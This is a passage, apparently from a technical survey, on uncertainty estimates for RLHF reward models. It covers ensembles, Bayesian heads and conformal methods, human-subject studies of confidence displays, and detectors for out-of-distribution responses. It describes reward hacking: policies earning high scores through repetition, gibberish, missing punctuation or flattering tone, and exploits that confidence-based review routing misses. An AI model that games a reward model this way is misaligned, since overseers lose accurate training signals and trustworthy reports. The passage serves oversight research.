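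The Bayesian head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the small heads scored higher when the training set was UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. On a general Qwen 3 backbone, the Bayesian head and the small heads did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the backbone's own features. Starting from a trained reward model raised both accuracy and the confident-right rate, most of all for the Bayesian head.

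The paper plots the confident-right and confident-wrong rates without listing their values, but the plots show that the confident-right rate rose faster than the confident-wrong rate fell as models grew. Gains in the ranking score shrank with model size, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence in larger models. For an overseer, this means that confident mistakes can persist even as a reward model becomes more accurate.

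The methods differed little in calibration. ECE generally stayed below 0.10 and bound error below 0.04, except that bound error rose sharply for small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The low ECE of the smallest models is weak evidence of their quality, because their probabilities clustered near 0.5, where a model can be well calibrated while barely distinguishing better responses from worse ones.

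The ranking also depends partly on the multipliers that set the width of the intervals, and these multipliers differed between methods. Wider intervals overlap more often, so a different multiplier would change both confident rates without changing how the method orders its judgments. Comparing AUROCs would avoid this problem. Developers can run this comparison because *RewardUQ*'s open-source package returns a reward with a lower and an upper bound for every response.

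### UARM against ensembles, dropout and other conformal methods

Pan and colleagues compared UARM, their reward model that predicts quantiles, with ensembles, dropout and several conformal methods. For each method, they ranked the test responses by uncertainty, kept the least uncertain half, and measured how well the method's scores predicted the ratings in that half. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the half's average rating, with the mean squared error in brackets.

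| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate (random half) | 0.357 (0.611) | 0.563 (1.481) | 0.850 (0.173) |
| Dropout | 0.369 (0.437) | 0.607 (0.949) | 0.863 (0.073) |
| Ensemble | 0.395 (0.433) | 0.632 (0.473) | 0.881 (0.110) |
| Split conformal | 0.378 (0.544) | 0.609 (1.345) | 0.866 (0.159) |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.409 (0.432) | 0.623 (0.406) | 0.881 (0.147) |
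| CLEAR, which calibrates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together | 0.521 (0.396) | 0.770 (0.432) | 0.940 (0.060) |
| UARM | 0.543 (0.387) | 0.794 (0.383) | 0.985 (0.013) |

Plain split conformal prediction did only slightly better than a random half, as expected, since it gives every response an interval of the same width.

R² and squared error can give different impressions. On HelpSteer, dropout cut the squared error by 28% compared with a random half, but R² barely changed. Together, these results imply that the ratings had a variance of 0.69 in the half that dropout selected, against 0.95 in the random half. Dropout had mostly selected responses with similar ratings, which are easy for any model to predict.

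UARM beat the best rival's R² by 0.016 on HelpSteer, 0.024 on UltraFeedback and 0.030 on PKU-SafeRLHF. These measures depend on both the quality of the scores and the quality of the uncertainty estimate, so UARM could lead because its median predicts ratings better, because its interval widths pick out the right half, or for both reasons.

Pan and colleagues state in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves downstream alignment, but their experiments are offline, scoring fixed test responses without training a policy. They list performance during reinforcement learning as a question for later research. Their results are evidence that UARM can find reliable scores among familiar responses, but they don't show what happens once a policy starts to exploit it.

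### Repeating the checks on the current policy's responses

All these checks can go out of date as the policy changes during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why more of the original data may not help. If a reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, training makes its errors smallest on the kinds of responses that are common in its data. Once the policy writes other kinds of responses, a different fit would be better, and even unlimited data from the old policy wouldn't produce it. A developer therefore needs fresh labels on current responses to repeat the tests of accuracy, calibration, bounds, discrimination and confident errors.

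*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a study by the developers of an AI judge, did several of these checks throughout a training run. The judge has 26 billion parameters and estimates the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The researchers calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and then left it unchanged. They used its probabilities as the reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy over 100 training steps. They took the true label for each of the policy's 25,600 answers from an answer key that the judge never saw.

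The judge's ECE on these answers was 0.074. A comparison judge built on the same base language model, which took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions, had an ECE of 0.141. The two judges were much closer in discrimination, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.943 respectively. The calibrated judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to inflate its reward.

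On harder problems the judge became overconfident. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the original policy usually failed, it gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The ECE rose to 0.11, while the AUROC was still high at 0.89. An overseer could have kept using the judge to rank answers, but its probabilities would have overstated how often they were correct. The researchers suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled hard answers but haven't yet tested this.

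Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. Accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the calibrated judge and to 75.5% with the comparison judge. The 1.3-point gap between the judges is within the noise of a single run. Training on the answer key itself gave 76.9%. *SWE-RM* (2025), on reward models for software engineering, argues that calibration errors distort policy updates and make training less stable. But the algorithm in the mathematics study compares each answer's reward with the average for eight answers to the same problem, so an error common to all eight cancels out. In 57% of these groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, which left little for a better judge to improve.

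The study covers one small policy, one run per reward and only mathematics, where an answer key can label every response. For open-ended tasks, people would have to label the responses, and a developer could afford labels for only a sample of them. The result is still more relevant to an overseer than any score on a fixed benchmark, because it concerns the responses the policy was producing.

### Choosing between the three families

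These comparisons don't show that one family of methods is best, and a developer can combine families, for instance by using a conformal method to scale an ensemble's spread. A developer also can't tell from a guarantee how many judgments will remain usable. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), AI judges assessed answers to factual questions and accepted only as many of their own verdicts as a 20% error limit allowed. On two difficult question sets, the larger judges could accept more than 80% of their verdicts on one model's answers, while the smallest could accept fewer than 15%.

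| | Ensemble | Bayesian head | Conformal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Epistemic uncertainty, from disagreement between reward models or heads | Epistemic uncertainty, from how loosely the data determine the final-layer weights | A range of likely ratings or a set of possible preferences, which can include disagreement between raters |
| Data needed | The preference pairs used for training | The preference pairs used for training | Separate labelled cases, ideally about 1,000, and new ones when the policy changes |
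| Compute needed | From one training run with small heads to several full runs, with a matching cost per score | One extra pass over the training pairs and a small calculation per score | Very little beyond scoring the labelled cases |
| Guarantee | None | None in practice, since the prior, the features and the approximation may all be wrong | Average coverage, as long as new cases resemble the labelled ones |
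| Typical failure | All members make the same error and agree | The embedding doesn't register what is new about a response | Misses concentrate in one kind of response, which the policy then learns to write |
| Decision it suits best | Limiting optimization, by showing which gains in reward the members dispute | Flagging unfamiliar responses, because it is cheap enough to run on all of them | Deferral, because labelled cases can set the cutoff for an acceptable error rate |

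## Showing uncertainty to people

Fresh labels can keep an uncertainty estimate accurate, but an overseer still has to read it and act on it. A literature search found no experiment in which overseers saw a reward model's uncertainty, although the search did not cover research on robots that learn rewards from people. *RewardUQ* and Pan et al. checked their estimates against labels but did not test them on human readers. The evidence on how well people use such estimates comes from studies in which they saw the confidence of other AI systems, such as classifiers, chatbots and an AI fact-checker.

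### One comparison in seven displays

A developer could present the comparison of responses A and B in at least seven ways.

| Display | What a reader can infer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation: "B leads by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1.42" | The lead is small beside the disagreement | A reader may picture most ensemble members near 0.5, but none is |
| Interval: "B's lead is between −0.9 and 1.9" | Either response could deserve the higher score | A reader may take it for a 95% interval, though it extends only one standard deviation each way |
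| Probability: "60% chance that a rater prefers B" | B is a slight favourite, which the reader can weigh against the cost of each error | Five members that all gave 60% would produce the same figure |
| Count: "three of five models prefer B" | The members are split | A reader may treat the members as independent, and a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 1.6 |
| Verbal label: "B is possibly better" | There is some doubt | Readers attach different probabilities to the same word |
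| Answer set: "A or B" | The method cannot exclude either response | The set is the same whether B's probability is 0.35 or 0.65 |
| Instruction: "review before use" | Someone should look at this pair | The reader doesn't learn why, and may take a missing instruction as approval |

The count and the average probability are both 60% here by coincidence. If three members gave B a 51% chance and two gave it 10%, three of the five would still favour B, but the average probability of B would be about 35%, which favours A.

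The standard deviation, the interval and the count reflect disagreement among the members, so they give some sign of epistemic uncertainty. The other four displays could look the same if the members agreed that raters are divided.

### Words, percentages and warnings

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of how language models interpret probability words, summarizes half a century of research on how people interpret them. Different people attach fairly similar numbers to each of "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely", but some read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50%. If a report says that response B is possibly better than response A, one overseer might choose A and another might consider either equally likely to be better.

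A developer could measure how people read different words before choosing which to use. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) collected 50,000 ratings from crowd workers, who scored from 0 to 100 how confident various phrases sounded. The study screened workers partly by how far their scores were from the average, so its data probably understate how much ordinary readers differ.

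Phrasing also affects how people respond to uncertainty. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

Percentages are less ambiguous, and people can learn to adjust for percentages that are consistently too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence figure could help them judge.

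Over 50 trials, participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. At the start, participants treated 50% confidence as about a 65% chance of being right. In one group, the AI was less accurate when it was more confident, and 44% of those participants had not learned to use its confidence by the end.

Overseers of a reward model would have a harder task. The confidence figures in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have been correct 97% of the time. The ensemble of preference models described earlier had an AUROC of only 0.670. Overseers also rarely learn right away whether a judgment was right, and the meaning of a given confidence figure can change as the policy learns to write new kinds of responses.

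When people get no feedback, uncertainty displays may change what they do without making them more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 people answer eight medical questions with the help of a language model that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty estimate, and the others saw one for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. Accuracy was 65.7% without an estimate and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one, but the differences were not statistically significant.

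The word-level display raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. When people saw estimates for each reasoning step, they opened a linked source on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%. More detail about uncertainty therefore did not make people more careful. The estimates came from the language model's own statements and word probabilities, which are often overconfident, so better estimates might have helped more.

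Confident advice also makes people more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their confidence was about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. That is reasonable if confident advice is usually right, but it could make the AI's confident errors harder to catch.

The closest evidence on instructions such as "review before use" is about warnings. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared a generic disclaimer with more specific messages about the risks of using language models for health information. The specific messages generally lowered people's trust in the models relative to web search, though the size of the effect varied by task. But the study measured trust and confidence, and trusting every reward slightly less does not help an overseer find the wrong ones.

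### Counts of agreeing models

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested something close to the "three of five" display. They asked 260 people to predict incomes, reoffending and dating choices with advice from one, three or five models. The models were decision trees from a single random forest, each 70% accurate. Like the members of an ensemble, they were trained on the same task with overlapping data. Participants answered first, then saw each model's prediction with a short explanation, then gave a final answer.

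Advice from three models made participants more accurate than advice from one on two of the three tasks, but five models brought no further gain. When five models split three to two, the advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and participants' confidence fell on two of them. An overseer who sees a split count may thus learn that a pair is doubtful without being better able to resolve it.

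Unanimity had a much stronger effect. On the income task, participants who disagreed with five unanimous models switched to the models' answer 88% of the time, compared with 30% when the models split three to two. Participants who had been right when the models were wrong kept their answer in only 20% of the unanimous cases, compared with 68% of the split ones.

Following a unanimous panel was usually sensible, because unanimous panels were highly accurate. The danger for an overseer is errors that all members share, such as the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. These errors produce unanimous counts, which people resist least. A display could add that the models share a backbone and training data, but this experiment did not test whether this would help.

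### Answer sets in a randomized trial

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks. The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds (20 possible labels), identify the emotion in a Reddit comment (10 labels), or classify a name in a sentence (10 labels). Participants were also randomly assigned to get no help, a model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set calibrated to contain the right label about as often as the model's top three. The conformal sets were smaller when the model was more certain, and averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 labels.

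People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three labels on every task, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations (59.1% against 55.4% on the emotion task). Cresswell and colleagues attribute the gain both to the sets' smaller average size and to the information each set's size gives about uncertainty. Conformal sets made people significantly faster only at classifying names. Participants chose from the sets about as often as the stated coverage warranted, with both figures at 92% on the emotion task.

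In these results, on two of the three tasks, the model's top label alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help, including conformal sets. On the emotion task, for example, it was right 67.2% of the time.

The benefit may also be smaller for pairs of responses. Conformal sets helped people most when they narrowed 10 or 20 labels to one. With only two responses, a set either contains both and excludes nothing, or contains one and just shows which response the reward model scored higher.

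Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a set doesn't show which member is more credible. Readers with no other information can choose directly from a calibrated probability once they know how harmful each error would be. With a set, they need a strategy of their own, and the paper describes several. A reader who divides the probability equally between A and B would treat the pair as 50–50 instead of 60–40. A reader who uses the set to check a first impression would find that impression confirmed, whether it favoured A or B. A cautious reader would choose the response with the less harmful worst case, which might be A.

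Readers may also mistake the coverage figure for the chance that the particular set they are shown is right. In the earlier example with 90% coverage, sets with a single response were right only 75% of the time. Showing the preference probability beside the set would at least let readers tell a 60–40 pair from an even one.

### Sending low-confidence cases to people

Confidence can also determine which cases people see. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* with 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini. The task was to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate, and the reference answers were majority votes among specially trained raters.

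The AI rater was a version of Gemini that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority. This is similar to counting how many members of an ensemble agree, except that all the runs came from one model. These confidence figures were fairly well calibrated.

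The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of ordinary crowd workers was right on 80.6%. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the crowd workers' vote for the other 280 sentences. This raised accuracy to 89.3%. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, show why using the crowd's vote helped even though it was less accurate overall.

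| Who judged | Right on the 280 low-confidence sentences | Right on the other 1,638 | Right on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on every sentence | 169 (60.5%) | 1,513 (92.4%) | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| People on the 280, AI on the rest | 200 (71.3%) | 1,513 (92.4%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

People were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the low-confidence sentences, but these were only 14.6% of the total, so the overall gain was 1.6 points. Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which may exaggerate it. However, a range of cutoffs below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

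### Ten displays for doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They set up ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the results for the same 280 sentences. "Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences from the group without help.

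| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% accurate | 61.5% accurate |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
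| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Only search results with selected evidence significantly raised overall accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. These figures are for individual raters, so they are lower than those for majority votes.

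When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together, their accuracy was 86% where the AI was right but only 69.8% overall. This implies an accuracy of about 45% where the AI was wrong, far below the 61.5% that people achieved without help. The display persuaded people whether the AI was right or wrong, and the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out.

People over-relied on the AI whenever its verdict came with a confidence figure, although its confidence on these sentences never exceeded 62%. The display labeled even 65% confidence "low", so a low-confidence label did not keep people from following wrong verdicts.

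It is less clear that the confidence figure caused the over-reliance. The display with evidence, reasoning and a verdict did at least as much harm without a confidence figure as with one. The result for a verdict with confidence was only narrowly significant (p = 0.042), and one display that the table lists as "no clear change" had almost the same estimated effect. The results better support the conclusion that a verdict can mislead people and that a confidence figure doesn't reliably prevent this.

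Other studies suggest that explanations can add to the problem. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, mostly when the predictions were wrong.

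All nine kinds of help in Jain and colleagues' experiment made people slower, and search results alone slowed them the most. A bonus for accuracy, offered to some groups, slowed people further but did not significantly raise their overall accuracy or stop them from over-relying on the AI's verdicts.

### How practice changed the results

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence display with 264 people to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. That vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. But this run was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first wave of raters, so some of the improvement may come from practice rather than from the evidence.

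A later wave suggests that practice mattered a lot. Individual raters without help averaged 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Sending the 280 doubtful sentences to unassisted people brought overall accuracy to 90.3%, and adding evidence brought it to 90.5%, so the evidence no longer made a clear difference. The display with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

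A display that helps new raters may be useless or harmful to experienced ones. A developer who tests displays on newcomers could choose the wrong one for the people who audit reward models regularly.

### From fact-checking to reward models

As with any model, sending cases to people raises accuracy only if people are more accurate than the reward model on those cases, and the overall gain depends on how many cases are sent. People will probably also rely too much on a reward model's wrong verdicts, since they relied too much on wrong verdicts in several unrelated tasks.

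Showing evidence succeeded in fact-checking, where a system can show quotations that readers can verify. This is harder to do with a scalar reward model, which returns only a number. The closest substitute might be to show similar pairs from the training data with the raters' choices, so that an overseer could see whether the reward model had learned from relevant cases. None of these studies tested such a display.

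Fact-checking also differs from comparing responses in that its questions have right answers. Raters may really disagree about whether response A or B is better, and if they do, an overseer who overrules the reward model only replaces one preference with another.

The sentences in Jain and colleagues' test came from ordinary Gemini responses, not from a policy trained to earn high scores from the AI rater. If a policy learns during training to write responses that the reward model confidently overrates, routing by confidence will not send those responses to people.

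Participants in these studies judged one case at a time. An overseer deciding whether a training run should continue has to interpret a summary of thousands of responses, and the results provide little evidence about how well people do that.

### A trial of a reward-model display

A developer could test a display directly on pairs of responses from the current policy. About ten careful raters per pair, none of them participants in the trial, would supply reference labels. The developer would set any cutoff in advance on other pairs, which avoids the weakness in Jain and colleagues' routing result. Random assignment would then place each participant in one of five groups, which would see

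- the two responses alone
- the responses and the reward model's preferred one
- the responses, the preferred one and its preference probability
- the responses, the preferred one and the count of ensemble members that prefer it
- the responses, with "review before use" on pairs the reward model is unsure about

The developer can measure the effect of reporting uncertainty by comparing the groups that see a probability or a count with the group that sees only the preferred response. In the group that sees instructions, the developer should also check accuracy on pairs that have no instruction, because people may examine those pairs less carefully.

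The analysis should score pairs that the reward model got right separately from those it got wrong, because averaging them together can obscure opposite effects. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news classification, found such effects when an AI helped annotators. Where the AI's labels matched the reference labels, annotators' own agreement with the reference rose from 68% to 76%. Where the AI's labels diverged completely, agreement fell from 26% to 18%. Annotators became more confident in both cases.

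A display's effect on overall accuracy also depends on how often the reward model is right. Suppose a display raises people's accuracy from 80% to 86% on pairs where the reward model is right and lowers it from 60% to 45% where it is wrong. If the reward model is right on 75% of pairs, overall accuracy rises by about 0.8 points. If it is right on only 60%, as might happen among deferred pairs, overall accuracy falls by 2.4 points.

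To detect such harm, the trial needs enough pairs that the reward model got wrong. It would need about 380 independent judgments of these pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 62% to 52%. The actual number would be higher because judgments by the same person are not independent.

Pairs on which raters disagree need a different score. Hullman and colleagues object that scoring decisions by whether they were correct in hindsight penalizes sound decisions that turn out badly and treats all errors as equally serious. With ten reference labels per pair, the developer could instead score a participant's choice by the share of reference raters who agree with it. If raters split 60–40 in favor of B, choosing B would score 0.6 and choosing A would score 0.4. The developer could also give more weight to more harmful errors.

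The developer should record the time spent on each pair and compare the display with other uses of that time, such as adding raters. In Jain and colleagues' first wave, combining an average of 5.5 unassisted ratings per sentence raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%.

After several practice sessions, participants would stay in their groups and judge new pairs. The group without help would need equal practice, or ordinary learning would look like an effect of the display. Half of the new pairs could come from the original policy and half from a later version, which would separate the effects of practice from those of changes in the policy's responses. In a final session, removing the display for half of each group that had it would show whether people had become better judges or had come to depend on the display.

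## Flagging responses unlike the reward model's training data

Labeling some responses with an instruction such as "review before use" requires a rule for choosing them. Reward models tend to make more errors on out-of-distribution responses, so these are the obvious candidates. But an unfamiliar response, an uncertain score and a wrong score can each occur without the other two. In these examples, the raters' marks are on the same scale as the scores from five ensemble members.

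| Response | Scores and marks | Unfamiliar | Uncertain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct recipe written as a play, a format missing from the training data | All members score it near 2.0, and raters' marks average 2.0 | Yes | No | No |
| An ordinary summary | Members' scores run from 0.5 to 3.5 with a mean of 2.0, and raters' marks average 2.0 | No | Yes | No |
| An answer in a list, a common format in the training data | All members score it near 4.0, but raters' marks average 2.0 | No | No | Yes |

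A detector can measure unfamiliarity or uncertainty without new human labels, but a person has to determine whether a score is wrong. A flag is only a reason to check the score, and its usefulness depends on how often flagged scores turn out to be wrong.

KL divergence is a poor substitute for a detector. As Wang and colleagues point out, it adds up changes in token probabilities regardless of their direction, so a policy can adopt a flattering tone while barely increasing the divergence.

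### Disagreement between reward models

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to detect out-of-distribution responses. They rescale each member's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then measure disagreement on responses from the starting model. They count a new response as out-of-distribution if the ensemble's disagreement on it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's responses.

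If the spread of members' scores followed a normal curve, 2.5% of the starting model's own responses would exceed this cutoff. But the spread can't be negative, so its distribution is lopsided. With two members whose scores differ by a normally distributed amount, 4.8% of the responses would exceed the cutoff. A developer should therefore count the false alarms on fresh responses from the starting model.

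To test whether disagreement tracks quality, Bukharin and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from a 70-billion-parameter one, which stood in for human judgment. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.05 on the starting model's responses and −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to provoke disagreement. Disagreement therefore seems to be a poor indicator of quality unless it is unusually high. The paper uses one symbol for both plain disagreement and a weighted difference between two scores, so it isn't clear which one the correlations use.

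The −0.70 also comes from a favourable sample. Training rewarded the policy for making the two models disagree, so it did not encourage responses that both models overrated. Ensemble members share errors of this kind because of their common pretraining and labels.

### Distance inside the reward model

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a response lies from a cloud of familiar ones, relative to the cloud's spread in each direction. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, calculate it inside InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training penalizes information in those numbers that doesn't help to predict preferences. The test has four steps:

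1. Run the starting model's responses through InfoRM and calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their compressed representations.
2. For a new response with representation s, calculate d² = (s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ).
3. Find the probability p that a familiar response would lie at least this far out. If the familiar representations are Gaussian, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each number in the representation.
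4. Flag the response if p is below 0.01.

Suppose the representation had only two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A response two units from the mean in the first number has d² = 1 and p = 0.61, which is unremarkable. A response two units from the mean in the second has d² = 16 and p = 0.0003, so it gets a flag, even though both responses are the same ordinary distance from the mean. With 128 numbers, familiar responses have an average d² of 128, and the cutoff is about 168.

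Miao and colleagues tested this on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 marked a response as reward hacking if it was badly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. The marked responses consistently lay further out than the others. The paper calls the share of responses with p below 0.01 the Mahalanobis outlier probability. In training against a standard reward model, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. On Llama 2, using it to help decide when to stop training gave a better policy than a KL penalty did, as judged by GPT-4.

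These results are encouraging, but the paper plots the distances without giving the share of hacked responses that the test catches or its false-alarm rate. GPT-4's three criteria describe fairly blatant failures, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the test catches subtler ones, such as invented citations.

The 1% threshold also needs checking, because Miao and colleagues discard the most extreme familiar responses before fitting the Gaussian. This shrinks the estimated spread and can push the false alarm rate above 1%. The test also measures distance from the starting model's responses, not from the reward model's training data. In these experiments, the starting models were trained on ShareGPT conversations and the reward models on Anthropic's preference datasets. A response could therefore resemble the starting model's usual responses and still be unlike anything the raters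 had compared.

A developer can't just run the test on an existing reward model, because Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard one did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. But they also used InfoRM to monitor policies trained against other reward models, so a developer could train an InfoRM model only to detect reward hacking.

### Words that the training responses make unlikely

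*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect unfamiliar wording. The reward model keeps the language model's original output layer beside the new one that gives the score. The original layer learns to predict each next token in the preference data. It then gives each token in a new response a probability based on the prompt and the text so far. If any token's probability falls below 0.0001, the response counts as unsupported.

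Dai and colleagues collected responses throughout reinforcement learning and paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. They then measured how often the reward model preferred the same response as the larger reward model that had labeled its training data.

| Run | Accuracy on supported responses | Accuracy on unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
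| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, and the reward model was clearly less accurate on them. But it still judged most of them correctly, and it misjudged about a quarter of the supported ones.

A single unlikely token is enough to flag a response, so longer responses are flagged more often. If each token independently had a 0.05% chance of falling below the threshold, about 5% of 100-token responses and 22% of 500-token responses would be flagged. Policies often write longer responses as training proceeds, and in this study ordinary training pushed them close to the length limit. Some of the rise in unsupported responses may reflect length alone. Comparing flag rates among responses of similar length would show how much.

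The test can show overseers which words triggered the flag. But it can miss a false claim in ordinary wording, which may contain no unlikely token. Dai and colleagues also leave unfamiliar prompts to later work, since every response to such a prompt may be unfamiliar to the reward model.

### A classifier trained on synthetic outliers

If a developer knows roughly what kind of text a reward model handles badly, they can train a classifier to recognize it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter language model to generate examples of unfamiliar text. For subjects far from the familiar text, the model first wrote a few examples, which then guided it in writing many more. After filtering out poor examples, the researchers froze a reward model and trained one extra layer on its internal representation to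 separate familiar text from the synthetic examples.

Abbas and colleagues' reward model picked the better response in 98% of chat comparisons on RewardBench but in only 58% of reasoning comparisons, so they treated chat as familiar and reasoning as unfamiliar. The classifier distinguished the two with 94.8% accuracy, close to the 95.2% achieved by a classifier trained on real reasoning examples.

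Telling conversation from mathematics and code is easy, though. The same paper's tests on toxic and harmful text show how much harder close cases are. Those tests used fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter classifiers instead of a reward model, and the figures below are for thresholds that wrongly flag 5% of familiar text.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Caught after synthetic training | Caught after training on real outliers |
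|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Mathematics problems | 100% | 100% |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 90% | 99.9% |
| One category of harmful exchange | Two other categories of harm | 44% | 78% |
| The same category | Two further categories | 34% | 49% |

A policy's new exploit would probably resemble the harder cases, because it develops from responses the policy already writes. Abbas and colleagues mention detecting overoptimization only as a future use. Wang and colleagues describe a related method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, which trains a classifier to distinguish genuinely good responses from exploits. This is closer to what an overseer needs than telling subjects apart.

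### Searching for bad responses with high scores

Waiting for a policy to find an exploit is risky, so Bukharin and colleagues train a separate policy to look for one. This policy earns a reward when the target reward model scores its response above the starting model's average for that prompt and a second reward model scores it very low. The second model's low score counts 8 to 12 times as much as the target model's high score. The researchers keep the responses that meet both the score requirement and the 1.96 cutoff.

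Four annotators then compared about 50 of these responses per target with ordinary ones, without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often the target preferred the response the judge considered worse.

| Target reward model | Human annotators | Llama 405B as judge | What the search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
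| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | High scores for long text with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 82% | High scores for text without punctuation |

Training a policy for too long against the same reward models produced such errors in only 18% to 24% of cases. Disagreement alone was not enough either. In an experiment with a larger reward model as the judge, 93% of the responses found scored above average with the target but had very low true quality, compared with 16% when the search gave both reward models equal weight.

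Bukharin and colleagues use these responses to retrain the reward model without further human labels. They pair each one with a good response from the starting model, mark the found response as rejected, add about 1,000 pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer found such responses. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, according to AI judges. In the experiment with a known true reward, the policies' best results improved only slightly, so the main benefit was more stable training.

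The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made results worse, perhaps because the found responses were so similar. Annotators did not consider every found response worse, so the automatic labels are worth spot-checking. The search also can't find a response that both reward models overrate.

### Choosing a threshold

Rates of 79% to 100% would be a misleading forecast for ordinary monitoring, because the search was designed to produce bad responses, which may be rare in a normal training run.

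Suppose a batch of 10,000 responses contains 100 with seriously wrong scores. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest flags 80 + 495 = 575 responses, and 14% of those flags are correct. Changing the threshold to catch more problems also produces more false alarms. The other two rows assume that the detector's readings for problems and for ordinary responses follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation.

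| False-alarm rate | Problems flagged | All flags | Flags that are right | Problems found in 200 random reviews of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56 | 155 | 36% | 56, with 45 reviews to spare |
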